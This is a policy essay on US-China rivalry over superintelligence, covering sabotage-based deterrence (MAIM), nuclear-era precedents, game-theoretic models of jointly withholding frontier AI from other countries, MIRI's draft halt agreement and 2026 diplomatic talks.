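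Misjudging whether a rival is building superintelligence could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might not notice a real project until it was too late to stop it. If missing one would mean permanent defeat, a nervous government has a reason to strike on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier. Spying adds to the suspicion, because an agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too.

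A threat also needs a red line, a point at which the saboteur would act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that there is no clear one in AI progress. A developer could automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Companies can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. A model may also improve considerably after training.

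Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be much more aggressive.

In their defence, Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as the red line and cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold.

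The comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, so even a vague threat would have a clear trigger, but a company could start fully automating its research without anyone outside noticing. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they point out that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This does not establish that MAIM would reduce the danger. For MAIM to do so, the two countries would need to set up, before a crisis, the inspections and regular talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

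### Whether sabotage would work

The best AI developers now depend on data centres that cost billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also argue that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Iran showed that data centres can be hit when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

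Stopping a whole national AI programme is much harder than hitting a building. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild, move its work elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. MIRI notes that if an attacker corrupted a training run, the developer could go back to an earlier saved version. Malicious software designed to destroy chips might not reach all of them, because the chips differ in design and belong to several companies. Those companies could also switch off the power once they noticed the attack.

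MIRI also reports that the United States and China have often sabotaged each other in tabletop exercises about superintelligence. This slowed both countries, but the author had not yet seen even physical strikes stop AI development in an exercise. A few games are weak evidence, because the organisers decide how well each attack works. Still, what is known about data centres supports this result more than the idea that a rival could simply switch off another country's AI.

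Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave their data centres vulnerable enough that rivals could sabotage them, and to build new ones far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. If a country started to bury or heavily fortify its projects, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as evidence of hostile intentions. The construction work would also take time and money that the country could otherwise spend on AI.

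But a country might have innocent reasons for better security, such as keeping terrorists out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that MAIM requires security strong enough to stop non-state groups yet weak enough for a rival state to see in and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed roughly this level of security in their plans against terrorism. It may be possible to aim for this level, but a company improving its defences against criminals could easily make them too strong for a rival state to get through, and Beijing would not know why it had done so.

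### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state might still try to build superintelligence even if sabotage would work. At worst, ordinary sabotage would stop a project that the state would otherwise have to give up anyway.

A short calculation makes the problem clearer. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *G* the value of succeeding, and *C* any punishment beyond losing the project. If the money already spent is gone either way, continuing is worthwhile when

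(1 − *m*) × *G* > *m* × *C*.

If a state faces no punishment beyond the sabotage itself, it should continue its AI project unless the sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, deterring the state requires an extra punishment at least a ninth as large as the prize, which is a great deal when the prize is world domination. MIRI similarly concludes that if the two countries can only delay each other's projects, they will have to threaten targets outside AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

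Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on defence, and threats aimed specifically at automated research might push it towards safer methods. They also think a state would be unlikely to continue if it expected increasingly severe attacks. The calculation supports them if the later attacks are severe enough, but deterrence then depends on whether the rival would really carry them out.

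Sabotage can provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept some chance of American domination rather than risk such a response. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument for deterrence into two claims, that China would be willing to sabotage the American project and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Either country might think the other was bluffing. An American president might also find it politically impossible to slow down under a Chinese threat, even if doing so was in the country's interest.

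Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or on the victim knowing who attacked it. This is true if the attacker only wants to break the project, but to send a warning, the attacker needs the victim to know who sent it and why. An anonymous attack could lead Washington to blame the wrong country.

MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that the United States and China will interfere with each other's AI projects than as a reason to expect peace between them. Barnett and Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage with three alternatives, and rate its risk of war as high and the risk that humans lose control of AI as medium. The one clear advantage they see is that it would slow AI development without requiring much trust between the two countries.

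Critics disagree about what to do instead. MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to detect than automated research, but limiting them would delay harmless uses of AI. Wildeford and Delaney mention the opposite policy, in which the United States would protect its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

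### What would make a preventive attack likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Burdette and Demelash for the research organisation RAND, examines whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. But Burdette and Demelash think an attack is much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

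Belief matters so much because leaders launch preventive attacks in response to a future they expect, as in Fearon's theory. A leader who expected superintelligence within months might bomb a data centre, but only if they also believed that the bombs would work and that the war would stay small. A leader who saw AI as an ordinary industrial technology would have no reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman think a government might persuade itself of that if it used only cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They cite a war game about very powerful AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in such a game know from the start that the technology is coming. Real leaders would be much less sure of that, and a war could destroy their cities.

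Import AI concludes from RAND's finding that experts who warn governments about how powerful AI could become may be making an attack more likely. But keeping quiet would be hard to defend, and the warnings are already public. It would be better to work on the other conditions for an attack. Alarming forecasts would be less dangerous if each country had good reason to think that it could survive the other's lead, or that an attack would fail.

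RAND researcher Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances to the other side, and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI, whoever wins the race, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Resilience partly conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which requires each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Stronger nuclear forces and civilian networks would make a rival's AI less frightening without creating this conflict, but protected data centres might look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

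### Three attacks on nuclear programmes, planned and real

The United States faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when it considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous, and officials looked at air strikes, sabotage by commandos from Taiwan, and help from Moscow. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe these deliberations in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000/01).

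In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that even a successful attack would probably delay China by only a few years. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, and in August they thought China was unlikely to test a bomb before the end of the year. In September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb on 16 October, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

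On 7 June 1981, in a raid that took minutes, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for a bomb. The UN Security Council condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme, which concentrated on enriching uranium. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme before it produced a bomb. Defenders of the raid say it delayed Iraq long enough to make this possible. Both accounts can be true, since the raid closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another.

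Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. It made centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while their operators saw normal readings. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged machines and later installed many more. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but those efforts suggest that sabotage has to continue for a long time. American bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, some 15 years after Stuxnet.

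None of the three targets had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the United States and China both have them now. Washington held back from attacking China in 1964, when it was far stronger and had much less to fear from retaliation. That restraint is probably the best historical reason to doubt that either country would openly bomb the other's data centres. Stuxnet is a closer precedent for what they might do instead, because governments can deny a cyberattack and its victim can choose not to respond.

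An AI programme is harder to sabotage than a nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but there is no comparable measure of how close a company is to superintelligence. Unlike a centrifuge, a model's weights can be copied and stored anywhere, so destroying the data centre that trained the model would take away computing power without destroying the model.

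A short delay could matter much more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, however. Setting back a rival's bomb by two years usually just postponed the threat by two years. The United States leads China in AI by only six to eight months, so an attack that delayed the American programme by a year could put China ahead. If Beijing believed that the first country to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, it might be tempted by sabotage even though it expected the Americans to rebuild.

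## Joint denial: how two rivals could keep everyone else out

The United States and China could work together to keep third countries from building frontier AI, even while they compete with and spy on each other. Both would have reason to do so even without trusting each other, because a third country with its own frontier model could sell to their customers, refuse their demands, or let thieves take the model.

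Suppose the United States and China share influence over world affairs 60 to 40, and a newcomer would take 10 points from each. Keeping it out would mean losing trade and diplomatic favours worth 12 points. Neither country would do that alone to save 10 points, but both gain if they split the loss and give up 6 each. If the newcomer were Japan, however, and it took all 20 points from China and usually sided with Washington, the United States would have no reason to keep it out and some reason to help it. Each country is therefore tempted to make exceptions for its own allies, and has to worry that the other will do the same.

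### The nuclear precedent

The Soviet Union would not join the United States in acting against China's nuclear programme, even after falling out with China. It had helped the programme in the 1950s, then withdrew its help as relations worsened. In July 1963 President Kennedy tried to take advantage of the quarrel. He told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow for talks on a partial nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, according to Burr and Richelson's history of the episode. In September 1964, a few weeks before China's first test, Washington raised the subject again with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted.

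The superpowers had more success with a general rule. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a nonproliferation treaty at disarmament talks in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise not to build one and accept inspections. In return, they can have civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Although China was one of the five, it at first denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992.

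Under the treaty, an exporter that refused to sell sensitive nuclear equipment could still lose the sale to a competitor. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and French and West German companies were planning to sell sensitive equipment to countries such as Pakistan and Brazil. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for exports. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It worked like a cartel, but restricted sales for security rather than to raise prices. France took part even though it had not yet signed the treaty.

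The countries that make AI chips and chipmaking machines already coordinate their exports to some extent, but at Washington's urging and mainly against China. Joint denial would require these countries to bring China into the group instead of targeting it.

### A theory of collusion

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) explains how two enemies could run such a system. Scholars had usually described the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal deal on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and the promise of disarmament.

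Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both voluntary compliance and coercion. Most countries prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they comply as long as they expect someone to hold their neighbours to the same rule. A few want nuclear weapons anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Suppose each superpower gains 20 from the system and loses 2 for every holdout the two of them coerce. With five holdouts, each superpower loses 10 and still comes out ahead. With fifteen, each would lose 30, and the system would collapse. Coercing some countries is therefore worthwhile for the superpowers only because most others comply voluntarily.

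The two superpowers needed each other partly to share this burden. Each also wanted to be sure the other would not exploit the situation, for example by protecting a country under pressure. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with archival documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. Both superpowers pressed reluctant countries to sign, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and avoided helping or reassuring countries that wanted the bomb. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had found otherwise.

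The theory is also meant to explain why collusion started so late. The superpowers could have promoted a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think France and China changed the superpowers' minds, because both became much more difficult allies as they acquired the bomb. France, for instance, tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

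The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by four scholars. He thinks the main cause was the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States, which made Washington care more about avoiding war than about sharing weapons with its allies. He adds that Moscow worried mostly about West Germany. Nuti also notes that both superpowers made exceptions when something else mattered more. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. Washington put aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

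If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing may not collude until allies with their own frontier models have caused them trouble, which has not happened yet. If Nuti is right, collusion becomes more likely as the American lead shrinks and each country becomes able to do the other serious harm with AI. With a lead of only six to eight months, that condition may be closer. But neither government now seems to fear the other's AI nearly as much as the superpowers feared each other's missiles.

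Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Even the old nuclear cooperation is under strain. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia could gradually weaken the system that keeps nuclear weapons from spreading.

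### A game of withholding and supplying

A simple game shows when two AI leaders could keep such a bargain. In each period, each leader either withholds frontier AI from third countries or supplies it. Supplying means handing over what a country needs for its own frontier system, such as model weights or very large numbers of chips. Selling access over the internet doesn't count, because the seller can cut the customer off. Each cell below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

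| | China withholds | China supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **United States withholds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States supplies** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States and China both withhold AI technology from other countries, they keep their joint lead. If only one supplies it, that country wins allies and customers at its rival's expense. If both supply it, they compete for the same countries and create new competitors.

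In a single round, the leaders face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by supplying, whether the other denies (4 instead of 3) or supplies (2 instead of 1). Both therefore supply and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both denied.

If the game continues indefinitely, fear of losing the bargain can keep both leaders honest. Suppose each withholds until it notices the other cheating, and then supplies for ever. As in Fearon's model, a payoff one period later is worth δ times as much, and cheating goes unnoticed for *k* periods. Withholding for ever is worth

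3/(1 − δ).

A cheater gets 4 for *k* periods and 2 in every period after that, which is worth

4(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 2δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ shows that withholding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δᵏ, which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

In other words, each leader must value payoffs *k* periods from now at least half as much as payoffs today.

| Periods before the other side notices (*k*) | Lowest δ at which withholding lasts |
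|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Impatience can make δ low, but so can the chance that the bargain ends for reasons neither leader controls. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a new government abandons the deal or a technical breakthrough makes it irrelevant. Then δ can't be higher than 0.7, even for a perfectly patient leader. If cheating takes two years to notice, δᵏ is at most 0.49 and the bargain fails. Fast progress in AI therefore makes joint denial harder to sustain, because neither side can count on the deal mattering for long.

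Joint denial is also harder to sustain when a leader can gain more by supplying alone. If a leader could get 6 that way instead of 4, the condition would become δᵏ ≥ 0.75. With *k* = 3, δ would have to be at least 0.91.

Even if both leaders are patient enough to keep a deal, they may take a long time to agree on one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, agreements are easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. Washington and Beijing could both want to keep newcomers out and still spend years arguing over which chips to withhold and whether Japan or Pakistan should get an exemption.

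The game also assumes that both leaders prefer mutual withholding to mutual supply, which may not be true now. Washington promotes exports of American AI, and Beijing lets Chinese companies give their models away. If a government values the sales and influence enough, its payoff when both supply could be 3.5 instead of 2, and it would have no reason to make the bargain.

### Why one open-weight release can end the bargain

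If a leader stops shipping chips to Brazil, the chips it has already sent will become outdated, but it can't take back model weights it has published. Once a model is public, withholding it has no effect, so even the leader that kept its promise loses the benefit of the bargain for that model.

The rival would notice a public release within hours, but punishment can't restore what the leaders have lost. The publisher may also be a company or a thief that doesn't care what happens to the bargain.

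Suppose ten companies in the two countries have frontier models. In each period, each company has an independent 2 per cent chance of publishing its model or losing it to someone who will. The chance that no model is released in a given period is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If one release ends the bargain, the condition becomes (0.82δ)ᵏ ≥ 0.5, because the leaders have less future cooperation to protect. With δ = 0.9 and *k* = 3, the left side is 0.73 without the risk of release and 0.40 with it. Since 0.40 is below the 0.5 threshold, the risk gives both governments a reason to cheat before the bargain ends anyway.

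How much a published model would undermine the bargain depends on the bargain's purpose. If the leaders wanted to keep terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, one sufficiently capable model would defeat that purpose. But if they wanted to stay ahead of other countries, they could still withhold the chips and expertise needed to train a better one.

A bargain would therefore have to bind companies as well as governments. China would probably give up more, because its companies publish more of their best models.

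### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence everywhere. They would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Unlike the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two countries would not be allowed to keep developing what they deny to others.

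The draft prohibits new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A small secret cluster could therefore do little with today's methods.

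But methods improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by about a factor of seven on its own. The draft therefore restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade monitoring. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

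The treatment of other countries resembles Coe and Vaynman's mixture of bargain and coercion. Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project. For a country outside the coalition, this would be joint denial, even though the two leaders had also stopped.

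Stopping AI development at home makes cheating more tempting than in the simple game, because a cheater might get superintelligence instead of a few more customers. If cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, δᵏ would have to be at least 0.875. A government that agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would have nothing to gain by cheating and would need little policing. The agreement would be hardest to keep between governments that were worried enough to sign but still thought they could control superintelligence.

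Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that authoritarian governments might abuse. They also admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The phrase "contain and verify" suggests a different sequence, in which Washington would first use chip controls to hold China back and then negotiate limits that inspectors could check. A larger American lead might get Washington better terms. But Beijing would have reason to reject an agreement that made its disadvantage permanent, and in the meantime it could build more of its own chips. Containment also encourages smuggling, which makes verification harder.

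### Verification and trust

An agreement to withhold AI from third countries would in some ways be easier to check than a worldwide halt. Inspectors would only have to know what American and Chinese companies were sending abroad, not what they were training. A shipment of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide for long, because the chips need a large data centre and a lot of electricity. A transfer of model weights would be much harder to detect, because even a very large model can fit on a few portable drives. The value of *k* might be less than a year for chips and several years for weights.

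A halt would require inspectors to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues consider voluntary declarations inadequate, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Smuggling would make the chips hard to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by more than a million. To give an honest count, Beijing would also have to reveal how many chips its companies had obtained in breach of American law.

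Inspectors would then have to check how the owners were using the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that future chips will report how they are being used, but until then they want inspectors to have continuing physical access. That would put foreign officials inside the most valuable data centres in both countries. Companies might reasonably fear that the inspectors would learn their methods, and military agencies might refuse to let inspectors in.

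An inspection system can also work for years and then fail quickly, because a government that still has its chips could expel the inspectors and start a large training run at once. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but it would also take away useful AI that Scher and colleagues try to preserve in their draft. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

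These are serious objections to a halt, but a narrower bargain does not need perfect verification. Under the condition above, each country only has to notice cheating soon enough for the loss of future cooperation to matter. A deal limited to large chip exports might meet that standard with customs records and satellite images. But it would not cover model weights, which are what a terrorist group would want.

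### What the two governments have discussed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The talks produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

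The talks resumed under Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a new round at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Some former officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably knows this too, which gives it a reason to reveal little.

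At the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim closest to joint denial. He said the two sides would work out practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting the most powerful models, Semafor's *Debatable* reports. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious software flaws, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model against banks. Bessent did not propose keeping such models from other governments.

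Bessent also made clear that the United States would negotiate as the stronger party. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that he called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and doubted there would be talks if China were leading. He expected to build American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world. In Nuti's account, by contrast, the superpowers came to terms because they were roughly equal.

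American politicians disagreed about the talks, but not along party lines. Semafor quotes the Republican senator James Lankford supporting a dialogue that might lead to some international agreement. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments then published matching announcements of a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

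ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI, but both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions third countries or limits on what either side can build or sell.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would be useful for joint denial, because two governments can't agree to withhold dangerous models without some agreement on which models are dangerous. But the tests would be just as useful if the governments only wanted safer products at home.

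Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Earlier that day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. He also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

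The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the more general Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites from the Xinhua news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

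Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### How far this is from joint denial

The talks so far are far from an agreement to keep other countries out of AI. Washington and Beijing have not publicly agreed on what to withhold or how to stop their own companies from supplying it, and they have announced no plan to jointly pressure a third country. A secret understanding is possible, since Coe and Vaynman found that the Cold War superpowers hid some of theirs. But it should still show in how the two governments act, and both continue to compete for customers abroad.

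China's public position also makes joint denial awkward. Xi has said that the AI organisation he proposes could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* (2025). In July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Joining the United States to hold back India or Brazil would contradict these statements. The Soviet Union also presented itself as a friend of newly independent countries, but it still promoted a treaty that limited them.

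Trump's opposition to international regulation rules out an agreement like MIRI's for now, but it would not prevent a private deal between the two leaders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group started as confidential meetings among exporters, and each government applied the conditions they agreed on through its own export laws. The United States and China could similarly agree to refuse certain sales without creating an international regulator.

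Keeping dangerous models from terrorists is a more realistic starting point, because both governments say they want it and neither would have to give up an ally. Even there, Washington's position is inconsistent. Bessent told Congress in September that he wanted more open models so that a few large companies could not dominate the industry, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. It is hard to encourage open models while keeping the most powerful ones from non-state actors, unless the two governments agree that nobody may publish models above a certain level of ability.

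The incident channel has a more encouraging precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, only five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and they had to settle several other disputes before agreeing on the treaty. An AI disaster that frightened both the American and Chinese governments might similarly speed up an agreement between them. A third country suddenly reaching the frontier might also do so, especially if both governments feared it.

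Other countries could also be shut out without any agreement between the United States and China. If American companies keep their model weights private and Chinese companies increasingly do the same, other countries will lose access to the best weights through separate commercial decisions. Meanwhile, Washington can limit those countries' access to chips, and Beijing can keep its AI researchers at home. This would be less reliable than a bargain, because either government could start supplying a country whenever that suited it, but it would require no inspections or trust.

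A deliberate deal would probably start with Washington asking Beijing to stop its companies from publishing the most dangerous models. Those companies would lose users and influence abroad, so Beijing would want something in return, probably looser chip controls, since it has complained about those most. But Washington kept the controls out of the September talks and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

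## What countries outside the duopoly can do

As long as the United States and China have no agreement to hold other countries back, each has a reason to supply those countries with AI before the other does. This helps countries outside the duopoly (the situation in which only two states can build the most capable AI), because they can use an offer from one supplier to seek better terms from the other. But if a country comes to rely on foreign AI in its hospitals and tax offices, the supplier can threaten to cut it off.

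How much the supplier can demand depends on how quickly the country could switch to another. Suppose losing its AI services would cost a country $2 billion a month until it switched suppliers. To avoid a cut-off, it should concede no more than $2 billion worth of trade or policy if switching takes one month, but it might concede up to $36 billion if switching takes 18 months. A supplier that wants influence therefore gains by selling products that are hard to replace, and may gain more this way than by refusing to sell.

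Buying finished AI also doesn't give a country the ability to build its own.

| What the country gets | What the supplier can still withhold | Help in building a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Everything, at once | Little, apart from distillation |
| Published weights | Only later models | Some, because engineers can study and adapt the model |
| Chips in its own data centres | Replacements and additional chips | A lot, if it has enough chips and skilled researchers |

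A leader that wants customers but no new rivals will prefer to sell access over the internet.

### What the two leaders offer

Under the American AI Exports Program, the US Commerce Department endorses complete packages of AI products, from chips to applications, and promotes them abroad. According to its call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), the program aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Normally at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and Americans should own most of the company behind the model. Chinese companies can't take part, even as subcontractors.

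Groups of companies submitted 78 applications (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026), and the department chose the first 33 on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will show foreign buyers a "menu" of the chosen groups' packages, which get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Faster reviews have mattered more to countries such as Brazil and Malaysia since the November rule.

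The programme lets a foreign AI company provide the model in a package only in exceptional cases, and only for its own country. The French company Mistral could therefore supply the model for a package sold in France. A German package could include a Mistral model only if the model were open-weight and an American company installed and supported it. Mistral can still sell to Germany by itself, but without Washington's help it would find it harder to grow into a European rival to the American companies.

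Washington also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries it formed in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told Congress that the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, he complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash", but also said that American-led systems must become the global default, which would give Washington similar leverage over the countries that depend on them.

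On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text. The signatories agreed to set up working groups and to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or economic leverage over them. The declaration contains no penalties and doesn't promise the signatories access to American models or chips.

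Signing on to Pax Silica did not exempt countries from American controls. On the same day, the Commerce Department released its November chip rule, which affected three of the signatories: Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* considers the group the best available forum for American technology policy, but finds few tangible results so far and warns that it will lose its value unless the partners see clear benefits.

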